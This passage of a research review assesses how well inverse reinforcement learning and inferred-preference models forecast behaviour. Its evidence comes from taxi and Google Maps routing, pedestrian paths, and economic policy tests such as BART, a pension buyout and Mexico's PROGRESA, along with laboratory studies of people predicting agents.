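In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, choosing by gain without a warm-up needed 20 journeys to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. With a warm-up, which took up a third of the budget, it caught up after about 60 journeys. The proof requires the warm-up, but it was a hindrance in practice, and Villin and colleagues consider their theoretical version too cautious.

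The method often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. Such mazes can be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed them as uninformative. A soft planner in an open maze with no reachable goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. Choosing by gain also takes less computation than environment design, because it reuses policies the observer has already computed, whereas environment design requires solving new planning problems for the candidate environments in every round.

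An observer who can record the agent in only one environment may still know which new environment they want to predict its behaviour in. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends taking that new environment into account while inferring the reward, instead of inferring the reward first and planning afterwards. According to Villin and colleagues, the method's guarantees require recordings that cover what matters in the new environment, which someone predicting behaviour in truly unfamiliar situations won't have.

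### Whether the original agent would plan again

Most of these simulated agents choose much as the observer assumes, so the experiments provide little evidence about procrastinators or commuters who overlook a toll. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption by studying an agent that is still learning what rewards its actions bring. The observer sees the agent's actions but not its rewards, and an early choice may reflect ignorance instead of preference. Even here, the observer only has to estimate each action's value to the agent, not forecast how the agent would behave in a changed environment.

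Villin and colleagues also consider an expert that is slightly mistaken about the task, or noisier than the observer thinks. They assume that some nearby reward would explain its behaviour under all the available dynamics. Their bound on the value gap then gains a term proportional to the true reward the expert itself gives up. This term remains however many recordings the observer has. A forecaster can largely ignore it, because the inferred weights approach those that reproduce the expert's actual behaviour, including its mistakes.

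In the experiment on the ant with disabled legs, the inferred reward predicts the ant's behaviour only if the ant relearns how to move. Fu and colleagues recorded a trained policy, then trained new policies for the injured body. Without further training, the original policy would have kept using the habits it had learned with four legs. A cloned policy would probably predict those movements better than the inferred reward, which leads to crawling.

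An experimenter could test both cases with little extra work by running the original policy in the changed environment twice, once as it was and once after retraining it on the true reward. For each run, the experimenter would record the policy's actions and compare the log loss of the reward-based forecast with that of the clone.

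## Held-out journeys of drivers and pedestrians

Researchers can retrain a simulated robot on its true reward, but they test forecasts about people on held-out journeys because nobody can write down a taxi driver's true reward. Travel suits this test because GPS devices and cameras record journeys cheaply, and a map shows where each move leads.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers in 12 weeks. They matched the GPS readings to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and divided the record into about 13,000 trips. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, they fitted a reward to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

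The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles driven on each class of road and the number of left turns. The same weights applied to every driver and every destination. For each test trip, the model predicted the route between a given start and end.

A follow-up, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, reused the drivers' recordings but trained on 80% of the trips. It also added the time of day, live traffic reports and a separate weight for every road segment. The table shows how much of the real routes' distance the predicted routes shared, and how many trips they matched for at least 90% of the distance.

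| Forecast | Distance shared | Trips matched | Distance shared (follow-up) | Trips matched (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored past turns | – | – | 62.4% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – | – |
| Action-by-action soft planner | 77.3% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The fastest-route rule gets 72.4% of the distance right without inferring any preferences. It needs only a map with speeds, a destination and the assumption that drivers want to arrive quickly. In the first study, using the inferred reward raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, a little under a quarter of the distance that the fastest route had missed. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing the map and the destination. Some of it requires no skill, because all sensible routes use much the same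 roads near the start and the end.

The follow-up had a larger gain over the fastest route, about 10 points. But it changed both the amount of training data and the features, so we can't tell which helped more.

The maximum entropy model also gave the real routes more probability than the action-by-action rule did. The average log-probability was −6.85 against −7.91, so a typical real route was nearly three times as probable under the maximum entropy model. This comparison may overstate the model's advantage. To save computation, Ziebart and colleagues restricted it to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which raises the probability of every route in that class.

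One set of weights fitted to 25 drivers predicts what a typical driver would do, which may be quite different from what a particular driver does. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* also surveyed 21 students about a familiar trip with seven possible routes. No route was the favourite of more than eight students under any conditions, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

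### Turns and destinations

The "stored past turns" in the table come from a Markov model, which predicts a turn by looking up what drivers did before at the same junction. It can restrict the search to earlier trips that followed the same roads or went to the same area. If it finds no match, it has to guess or relax the restriction.

Ziebart and colleagues compared Markov models with a model that used the inferred reward on 55,725 turns, giving the reward model the destination of each trip. A random guess was right 46.4% of the time, the best Markov model 86.2%, and the reward model 91.0%. Adding time of day and traffic reports raised the reward model's accuracy to 93.2%.

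The Markov model was right 85.8% of the time when it ignored the destination, but only 59.3% of the time when it divided the map into four million possible destination cells. Accuracy fell because hardly any earlier trips had passed the same junction on the way to the same cell. The reward model can use the exact destination without this problem.

A gap of seven points per turn makes a large difference over a whole journey. If errors were independent, a model that got 93.2% of turns right would get 20 turns in a row right about 24% of the time, while one that got 85.8% right would do so about 5% of the time. This helps explain why the Markov model did so badly on complete routes, where even the fastest-route rule beat it by ten points.

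The reward model had a smaller advantage when it had to infer the destination from the first part of the trip. Its main competitor, Predestination, divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers take efficient paths through them. After 10% of the trip, the reward model's estimate was off by 6.7 kilometres on average, compared with 7.7 for the best version of Predestination and 9.3 for the best Markov model. After 60%, Predestination was slightly more accurate, with an error of 4.5 kilometres compared with 4.7 for the reward model. Both methods assume that people head fairly directly for their goals, and the reward model's detailed road preferences added little to that assumption later in the trip.

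### Neural networks and unseen destinations

The Pittsburgh model scores a route by adding up its road features, each with a fixed weight. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) instead used adversarial IRL to train a neural network as the reward, so that a feature's importance could depend on the rest of the trip. They used data from 24,470 taxi trips with passengers in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. They left out trips of fewer than 15 links because about 80% of those followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them.

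On the longer trips, the adversarial model beat a cloned policy, GAIL and the standard route-choice models from transport research on every measure. Zhao and Liang also tested all the models on destinations that appeared in none of the training trips. The cloned policy did much worse than the adversarial model with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well with 10,000.

This result supports inferring a reward when data are scarce, but it is weaker evidence for replanning than it seems, because the forecasts came from the policy that Zhao and Liang trained alongside the reward, and no planner worked out new routes from the reward. At every link, the policy's inputs included the length of the shortest path to the destination and the number of turns along it, both computed by an ordinary route planner. Without these features, the model's routes often went in circles and never reached the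 destination. The cloned policy received the same features, which probably helped it catch up on destinations absent from its training data.

Zhao and Liang also moved towards forecasting individuals by having the network learn a short numerical description of each of the 50 drivers with the most trips. This raised the average log-probability of the real routes from −4.21 to −3.87, so the network assigned a typical route about 40% more probability. The gain is modest and requires a long record for each driver.

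### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, all from a two-week period and split by date. They counted a forecast as correct only if the best path under the inferred reward matched the recorded route exactly.

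Worldwide, the fastest route was correct for 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the inferred reward raised it to 49.6%. Barnes and colleagues report the last step as a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in fewer cities, the relative gain was 24.1%.

In their results from nine metropolitan areas, more than half of the improvement for cars came from weights attached to particular roads. The hand-tuned rule scored 42.7%, a neural network that computed the reward from road features scored 46.3%, and giving every road segment its own weight as well raised the score to 50.3%. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a usable road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The model corrected this mistake by giving the road a large positive reward.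 The correction improves forecasts for trips through the gate, but it isn't a preference of the drivers and doesn't help predict whether they would use a new road.

A forecast can name more routes correctly and still give worse probabilities. A model with a weight for each road and no neural network found the exact route 49.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the neural network alone. But its average log loss was 26.7, against 3.6 for the neural network, so it must have given almost no probability to many of the routes people took. Poor probabilities matter to a city that wants to know how many cars will use each street, though not to a navigation service that shows only one route.

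The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. With the most flexible reward, Ramachandran and Amir's planner, the maximum entropy planner and a new hybrid all scored between 49.9% and 50.3%. The hybrid uses a soft planner for a limited number of steps, then follows the single best path. It worked best with a limit of ten steps. Barnes and colleagues suggest people may plan similarly, comparing many nearby options and only approximating the rest of the journey.

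They also tested weights from one region in another. Weights from Barcelona lost 9.1% in accuracy in Syracuse, New York, while weights from Syracuse lost only 0.2% in Barcelona. Drivers in the two places may want different things, or Barcelona's roads may have given the model little information about features that matter in Syracuse.

A more serious problem is that Barnes and colleagues recorded the trips while people were using the app's navigation mode. When people follow spoken directions, their routes reflect the app's recommendations as well as their own preferences. Tran and colleagues object that routes selected by a platform need not reveal the preferences of the population. The inferred reward may still predict app users' routes well until the app changes its recommendations.

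### Pedestrians in familiar and unfamiliar scenes

People on foot don't have to follow a road network, so the observer divides the ground into small cells and treats each step to a neighbouring cell as an action. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) inferred a penalty for entering each cell from features of the surroundings, so that a robot could plan paths that hinder people less. They argued that penalties based on features would still apply if a place were physically changed, and even in entirely different places.

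Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues tested the second claim in *Activity Forecasting* (2012) with 92 videos from two outdoor scenes. The videos showed people walking to a car, walking away from one or passing through. Software labelled the ground and objects in each scene as grass, pavement, car and so on, and the observer inferred how strongly each type of surface or object attracted or repelled people.

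In the scenes used for training, and given the real destination, the model with the inferred reward had a log loss of 1.59 per step. A random walk scored 2.20, a model that stored past movements at each location 2.15, and a one-step model that used only the neighbouring cells 1.94. The reward model typically gave the person's actual step a probability of about 20%, compared with 14% for the one-step model and 11% for the random walk. But the one-step model wasn't given the destination, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the inferred preferences.

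For the transfer test, Kitani and colleagues drew sample paths from each forecast and measured how far they were from the real path, in pixels on a map of the ground. In scene A, the average distance was 10.4 with weights from scene B and 9.9 with weights from scene A itself. In scene B, the weights from scene A did better than scene B's own, with an average distance of 7.5 against 9.0. They attribute this to the larger number of training videos from scene A.

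The preferences clearly carried over between these two scenes, which had similar contents. However, the transfer test didn't compare the method with any other, so it can't show that inferring a reward was necessary. A later study, *Knowledge Transfer for Scene-Specific Motion Prediction* (Ballan et al., 2016), suggests that it may not be. It recorded how people tend to move across each kind of ground patch, then transferred these statistics to a new scene with similar elements. It reports accurate predictions without inferring any reward.

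### Predictors trained directly on recorded paths

Many motion predictors learn to continue a path by training directly on large collections of recorded paths. Recent comparisons between these predictors and IRL are harder to interpret than their headline results suggest.

The most relevant comparison is in *GoIRL* (2025), which uses IRL to predict the movements of road users. It changed which parts of a traffic scene counted as drivable, then compared its forecasts with those of DSP, a predictor based on behaviour cloning. The IRL forecasts adapted to the new layout, while the DSP forecasts did not respond appropriately. We would expect this advantage from the argument for rewards. But the evidence consists of illustrated examples. The IRL forecasts look reasonable, but their accuracy is untested because no real driver went through the altered scenes.

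*Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same pedestrian prediction network performed better on every benchmark tested when trained by reinforcement learning instead of ordinary supervised learning. The reward is based on the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one, so despite the title, the observer doesn't infer what the pedestrians want. The result is good evidence that the training method matters, but it has almost no bearing on inferred goals.

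Directly trained predictors can also adapt to new places. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) gives its network a few example paths along with the path it must continue. The system first picks examples that resemble the person's recent movement, then makes a rough forecast and uses it to pick better examples. This method needs suitable examples, whereas a reward based on features needs only a description of the place.

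These studies suggest that an inferred reward predicts better when there are few recorded journeys, the map is good and the destination is some distance away. A direct predictor can do as well when data are plentiful, as the Shanghai clone did with 10,000 trips. It can also more easily use details that a planner's description of the state leaves out.

A driver who has already used a road on a trip is unlikely to want it again, but a planner that uses only the car's present position can't take this into account. In *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, adding the driver's last five decisions to the state would have increased the number of states from about 316,000 to 23 million. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009) instead scored each turn by adding the planner's estimate of the best route onward to a directly learned score based on the trip so far. This removed about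 18% of the errors that the planner made alone. On paths through an office, adding a person's recent changes of direction also improved the forecasts, although the test included only 20 paths, perhaps from fewer than 20 people.

Later pedestrian predictors divide the task similarly. Deo and Trivedi (2019) used one model to propose goals, an IRL model to plan paths to them and a third to turn the plans into realistic movement. They found that the combination generalised to new scenes in drone footage. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) also feeds plans from a maximum entropy policy into a directly trained network. The predicted paths fitted the layout of the scene better over longer periods than those from networks that receive no such plans.

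### Held-out trips in an unchanged world

All the scored road tests used journeys through a largely unchanged network. The journeys had new starting points, new destinations and sometimes streets that the training trips had missed. Tran and colleagues therefore treat held-out journeys as evidence about the same population, network and kinds of action, and ask for evidence from real interventions before concluding that the reward itself is right.

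New destinations are an especially weak test of an inferred reward because, in a model like the Pittsburgh one, the parts of the reward that behaviour leaves undetermined cancel out along every route. Two observers could therefore infer very different rewards and make the same forecasts for thousands of held-out trips, but disagree if a junction changed how it worked. Restricting the reward to measured features reduces this risk only if the true reward depends on those features alone.

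The same problem affects features that always occur together, like the cyclist's dog and potholes. If every fast road in a city is also wide, held-out trips can't show whether drivers prefer speed or width. The difference matters once the city lowers the speed limit on a wide road.

Zhao and Liang deleted one link from the Shanghai map, recomputed the features and showed which routes each model predicted for the changed network. They had no record of what drivers do when that link is closed, so they could only judge the results by intuition. Their adversarial model predicted plausible detours, but a simple shortest-path rule would also produce a detour.

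Ordinary travel records may allow better tests. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* included reports of accidents, congestion and closures, updated every 15 minutes, but its overall score combines the trips affected by these events with all the others. An observer could train only on trips made when no roads were closed, then predict only the trips whose usual route was blocked, using the fastest open route as the baseline. This would show whether the inferred reward predicts which detour drivers choose, provided the observer also knows whether each driver had heard about the closure before reaching it.

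## Economic forecasts checked after the world changed

Zhao and Liang deleted a road from their map of Shanghai and predicted how taxi drivers would respond, but they could not check the prediction. Economists have occasionally been able to check such predictions because a railway opened, an employer changed its pension offer, or a government started paying parents to send their children to school. They fitted a model to the choices people made before the change and compared its forecast with the choices people made afterwards.

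### A bus company's engines

The standard example of inferring a planner's costs concerns one man. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher saw how many miles a bus engine had run and decided whether to keep or replace it. In Rust's model, Zurcher's reward for the month is:

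- keep: −c(x) + shock
- replace: −K − c(0) + shock

Here x is the mileage, c(x) is the cost of running an engine with that mileage, and K is the cost of replacing it. As in other dynamic discrete choice models, the shocks make Zurcher a soft planner. Rust inferred the costs from the mileages at which Zurcher replaced engines.

A simpler version shows how this leads to a forecast. Suppose there are no shocks and no discounting, and an engine's monthly running cost rises by c every month. Replacing engines every T months then costs K/T + cT/2 a month on average, which is lowest when T = √(2K/c). A manager who replaces engines every 60 months therefore reveals that the replacement cost K is 1,800 times c. If replacement became twice as expensive, this manager should wait about 85 months, but a model that had only copied the habit would still predict 60.

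*Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* reproduced Rust's 12 original estimates and six tests of whether Zurcher looked beyond the current month. Correcting the way earlier researchers had processed the data changed the results only modestly. This supports the calculations, but because all the evidence comes from the old record, it doesn't show whether Zurcher would have waited longer to replace engines if they had become more expensive.

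### San Francisco's new railway

In 1971 the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway was under construction around San Francisco, and the economist Daniel McFadden saw a chance to test a forecast for a new travel option. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. His team surveyed commuters, fitted a model to their choices and forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

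*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) gives a less favourable account of this apparently near-perfect result. The model was a soft planner for a single choice, fitted to 771 workers before BART was available to them. They could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus that they reached on foot or by car. The inferred weights implied, for example, that workers disliked a minute of walking as much as losing 2.4 minutes' pay, and a minute on a bus as much as losing 0.9 minutes' pay.

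To add BART to the model, Train calculated its fares and travel times. The model also needed a value for everything unmeasured, such as comfort or safety. Train assumed this value was the same for BART as for a bus reached in a similar way. Here is how the forecast compared with people's choices.

| Way to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
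| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The model forecast a total share of 12.3% for BART, almost twice the actual 6.8%. Train then removed the option of walking to BART, dropped the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares. BART's total became 6.3% in the forecast and 6.2% in reality, and the other shares also match those that McFadden published. The near-perfect forecast therefore appears to include a correction that Train could make only after seeing which part had failed.

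Even with the correction, such close agreement was partly luck. If four people made up 0.63% of the sample, the sample had about 635 people, and only about 39 of them reached BART by car or bus. With so few passengers, the measured share could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower.

Train tested whether the error arose because the soft planner treated similar options as separate, as it did with the second tunnel. Models in which commuters first chose between driving, sharing a car and public transport still overpredicted public transport use by 22% and 35%, compared with 37% for the original. A model fitted after BART opened offered better evidence of the cause. In that model, walking to BART had an unexplained disadvantage that walking to a bus didn't have, although commuters gave a minute of walking about the same weight in both cases. The weights on the measured features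 may therefore have remained accurate enough, while the assumption about the unmeasured qualities failed.

The description of the new situation was also wrong. Train's team had estimated walking times to buses from a plan for 1980, which included routes that didn't exist in 1975. The walks in the model were too short, so it probably predicted too many bus passengers for that reason. Train called these explanations tentative. McFadden blames an overestimate of people's willingness to walk, and concedes that the team was "right for the wrong reasons".

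### A temporary pension offer

In 1982 a large American company unexpectedly offered some of its older office workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they left that year. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, used the offer to find out how complicated a model of retirement needs to be. They fitted three models to the decisions of 993 men in 1980, then used each to predict how many of the 800 still at the company would leave in 1982.

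The simplest model, a probit, uses a weighted sum of measures such as pension wealth and next year's earnings to directly predict the probability that an employee leaves. In the option value model, the employee compares leaving now with the best single date for leaving later. The dynamic programming model also accounts for the employee's ability to change plans as circumstances change, which makes staying more valuable. One version of this model is the soft planner, and another assumes normally distributed shocks.

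The table compares each model's predicted departures at each age with the actual ones, using a chi-squared statistic where lower values mean a closer match.

| Model | Error in 1980 | Error in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Probit with age and a calculated gain from staying | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit with pensions and earnings | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, soft planner | 38.2 | 33.5 |
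| Dynamic programming, normal shocks | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The probit with pensions and earnings fitted the 1980 data best but greatly overestimated departures in 1982. The probit that used age predicted almost no response to the bonus, because age had explained much of the pattern in 1980 and the bonus didn't change anyone's age. An observer who chose the model that best fitted the 1980 data would have predicted 1982 badly.

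The planning models correctly predicted a large response. The share of 60-year-olds who left rose from 11.3% in 1981 to 42.5% in 1982, and the option value model predicted 42.4%. The model did much worse at other ages. It predicted that 16.2% of 56-year-olds and 45.4% of 65-year-olds would leave, but 4.3% and 89.5% did. The error at 65 had already appeared in 1980. Lumsdaine and colleagues attributed it to a custom of retiring at that age, which pay and pensions don't explain.

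The more complex dynamic programming model had a lower chi-squared error in 1982, but Lumsdaine and colleagues thought the option value model followed the pattern of departures slightly better. They concluded that neither was noticeably superior.

The two dynamic programming versions also forecast similar departures but imply different preferences. Employees value income a year away 62% as much as income now in the soft planner version, and 92% as much in the other. This difference matters when the policy changes again. Lumsdaine and colleagues used both versions to predict what would happen if the state pension were no longer available before 65. The soft planner version predicts that annual departures at age 62 would fall by about a third, from 26.9% to 17.7%, while the other predicts a fall of only 15%, from 24.1% to 20.5%. We can't tell which prediction to believe from the versions' success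 in forecasting the response to the bonus.

### School subsidies in Mexico

Mexico's PROGRESA programme pays poor families whose children attend school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly chose 320 villages where eligible families would receive the payments and 186 for comparison. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) predicted the effect of the payments with a model fitted only to families who weren't receiving them. These included families in the 320 villages before the programme began.

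School was free, so nobody had ever observed these families responding to a change in its price. But a child at school can't earn a wage. In a simplified version of the model, schooling is worth α pesos to the average family, with a normally distributed variation of size σ, and a working child earns w. The probability that a child attends school is then:

P(school) = F((α − w)/σ)

F is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of b pesos changes the expression to F((α − w + b)/σ), just as cutting the child's wage by b would. Researchers can therefore use differences in children's wages to predict how families would respond to a subsidy, provided families treat a peso from the government like a peso the child earns. Todd and Wolpin point out that Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago dropped this assumption in a rival model, but had to use data from families who already received the subsidy.

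In Todd and Wolpin's full model, parents look ahead and decide each year whether to have another child and which children should study, work or stay at home. The table shows their results for children aged 12 to 15 in landless families that received payments in 1998, with effects in percentage points. The experimental effects depend on whether the comparison is with other villages, the previous year, or both.

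| Children | Attendance forecast | Actual attendance | Effect forecast | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% | 11.7 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% | 12.1 | 3.1 to 6.8 |

The attendance forecasts are very accurate for both sexes, but for boys this is partly because two errors cancelled. The model predicted that about 65% of these boys would attend without the subsidy, whereas 72.5% of boys in the comparison villages did, and it overestimated how much the subsidy would raise attendance. The experiment measured this effect imprecisely, since only 262 boys were in the subsidised group. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the experimental effect for boys was larger and similar to that for girls, so the model's error may be smaller than it appears in the table.

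The model's forecasts were worst for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It predicted attendance of 58.7% for girls and 66.7% for boys, but the actual rates were 51.5% and 58.3%. These groups were small, with 66 girls and 96 boys. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to examine a policy of paying only for grade six and above, at higher rates. It predicted that this would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter at almost the same cost, but that forecast relies on how older children respond, including these two groups.

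### Why a changed world is a harder test

Ordinary tests of fit are weak evidence partly because researchers revise their models until they fit. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge choosing the form of the family's reward partly in this way. A new policy can expose mistakes that such revisions hide by separating factors that used to change together. In the pension data, age and the financial gain from retiring were closely linked until the bonus changed only the gain.

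Random assignment makes the test stronger still. The employees who left in 1982 may have responded to more than money. Sylvester Schieber, a pensions consultant who commented on the study by Lumsdaine and colleagues, observed that employees also learn from such an offer that the business is doing badly. In Mexico, the comparison villages show roughly what attendance would have been without the subsidy. But a short experiment may end before everyone has adjusted. If fewer children look for work, employers may have to pay more for those who do. Todd and Wolpin calculated that a 25% rise in children's wages would reduce the subsidy's effect on schooling by 15% for girls and 31% for boys.

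Even when researchers don't fit a model to the new data, they may know the result when they choose the model. All three comparisons appeared after the outcome was available, and for BART, knowing the outcome clearly influenced the best-known figure. Publishing the forecast before the change would prevent this.

A few successes also don't show how often such forecasts fail, especially if researchers are keener to publish successes. Todd and Wolpin described tests on new data as sparse, and one they cite had mixed results. In that test, Keane and Wolpin fitted a model to young men's careers up to age 26 and used it to forecast their later jobs. Its forecasts were better than a purely statistical model's for white-collar work but worse for blue-collar work. Checking every case can uncover large errors, as it did for official rail forecasts, although these don't necessarily rely on inferred preferences.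 Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded American urban rail projects then in operation. The forecasts exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

Most of these economic tests also score totals, which can be right even when the predictions for individuals are poor. If 60 out of 1,000 commuters always take the train, a model that gives everyone a 6% chance predicts the total perfectly but can't tell which commuters they are. Even on the data used to fit it, Train's model predicted only 67.8% of commuters' choices correctly, while guessing that everybody drove alone would have been right for 55.6%. Schieber raised the same problem about the pension offer. An employer needs to know which employees will leave as well as how many, and Lumsdaine and colleagues had tested only how many. McFadden's team interviewed the same people before and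 after BART opened, so an observer with such records could score the forecast for each commuter.

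## Laboratory studies of people and animals

Psychologists have studied inverse planning as something people may do when they watch somebody else. Their experiments can show that people predict others' behaviour by inferring their goals, but not that the predictions are correct. Only a few laboratory studies also compare predictions with what the person or animal did next.

### Guessing where a figure is going

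In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. In the first experiment, the animation stopped partway along each path, and 16 participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, 16 participants saw a longer path and rated how likely the dot was to have been heading for each goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete journeys, then judged which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point.

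Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models. All four use a soft planner and Bayes' rule, but they differ in the kinds of goal they allow. The models forecast a new path by averaging over the possible goals, as an observer does when a driver's destination is unknown.

The table shows how strongly each model's output correlated with people's ratings.

| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
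|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the dot's latest move predicted people's ratings almost as well as the best planning model did, because most of the dots headed fairly directly for their goals. It did worse when the wall had a gap, because the latest move doesn't show whether the dot has passed up a shortcut. When the dot went around the wall anyway, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal behind the gap.

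The third experiment is the closest to forecasting. Participants expected the dot to take a direct route from the new starting point when a wall explained the bend in its earlier path. When the dot had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass the same spot, they expected it to do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model, which had matched people best in the first two experiments, could explain any detour as a change of goal, but it then predicted equally arbitrary changes in the future.

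These correlations describe how people forecast but don't measure their accuracy, because the experimenters drew the paths themselves and there was no actual next journey to compare with the forecasts. Baker and colleagues had also told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens moving towards goals, which encouraged them to reason about goals. The third experiment changed only the starting point, although *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, had described a model that also covers changes in the obstacles. Experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others suggest that even infants of 6 to 12 months expect a figure to take an efficient path to the same goal after its surroundings change.

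### Learning from someone with different tastes

Copying someone's choices works badly if they want different things from you. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* describes an experiment in which 43 people watched two agents choose between slot machines that paid out in food. The participants first learned which foods each agent liked. One agent shared their tastes and the other had the opposite ones. Participants never saw what the machines paid, but on a third of the trials they had to choose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat the food it paid out.

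After watching the agent with opposite tastes, participants chose their best machine as often as they did after watching the similar agent, but chose the worst one more often and the middle one less often. This pattern differs from a simple reversal of the agent's choices, which would swap the best and worst machines and leave the middle one where it was. A model that inferred the hidden payouts from the agent's choices and tastes fitted almost every participant better than an imitation model that could reverse the choices. It also fitted better than a model that learned which machines an agent preferred but did not take the food into account.

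This is good evidence that people look for the reasons behind a choice. But the participants already knew what the agents wanted and had to infer what each machine paid. They also used their conclusions to choose for themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether they could predict an agent's next choice.

### Forecasting with short programs

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored forecasts against behaviour and questioned whether goals are the right thing to infer. Someone who steps onto a crossing is probably following a familiar script, such as waiting for the green light and then walking. We can predict the person's next few steps without knowing where they are going or why.

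Their method, ROTE, looks for a short computer program that behaves like the agent. A language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did, then writes 30 Python programs that might have produced it. A program can keep track of an internal state, such as whether the agent is patrolling or carrying something. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

P(program | record) ∝ P(program) × product of P(action | observation, program) over the record

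The prior, P(program), is the probability the language model gave the program's text. Each program outputs one action at a time, which gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six actions and ε at 0.1, a correct prediction has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so each extra correct prediction makes a program 45 times as probable. ROTE replaces programs that make no correct predictions, and forecasts the action with the most weight. The calculation resembles Bayesian reward inference, except that the observer doesn't need a planner to turn a program into behaviour.

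Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with walls and coloured blocks, where ten scripted agents patrolled or moved blocks. They also asked ten people to do the same ten tasks in their own way. A third test used a household simulator. Agents run by language models did chores, and the observer had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

One competing method was AutoToM, a form of inverse planning in which a language model proposes the agent's possible goals and beliefs. Another asked a language model for the next action. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached with any of three language models, and the accuracy of a uniform guess for comparison.

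| Forecast | Scripted agents, several steps | People, several steps | Household agents, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% | 53.7% |
| Language model asked directly | 34.0% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| AutoToM | 20.2% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Uniform guess | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.3% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning in all three tests, although the cloned policy for the grid world had been trained on hundreds of journeys by the scripted agents. ROTE needed only about 20 steps from the agent whose behaviour it was predicting.

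The comparison with inverse planning is much less informative. AutoToM, the inverse-planning software, did little or no better than uniform guessing, and with two of the three language models its accuracy was exactly zero in every test. Random guesses would sometimes be right, so the software probably failed to produce usable forecasts. A fairer test would use a planner that knew the map and had a sensible list of goals, and the experiment doesn't show that ROTE would predict better than such a planner.

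Jha and colleagues also had 25 people watch an agent take 20 steps and then predict its next five actions. They found no significant difference between ROTE's accuracy and the human predictors', whether the agent was a person or a script. With so few predictors, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. However, the predictors had seen three earlier journeys by the same agent, which ROTE had not.

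ROTE and people had similar averages, but ROTE did better on repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People did better when a player was trying to achieve something, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and on one of the patrols. Since every player had instructions to follow a script or do a simple task, the experiment can't show how much of everyday behaviour is scripted.

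### When a routine stops serving its purpose

Scripts take little computation to run. Inverse planning can take a lot, because it has to work out repeatedly what the agent would do under each possible goal. ROTE is slow to make its first forecast, but it can then run the same programs for as many further steps as the observer wants, whereas the other methods that rely on language models have to generate new text at every step.

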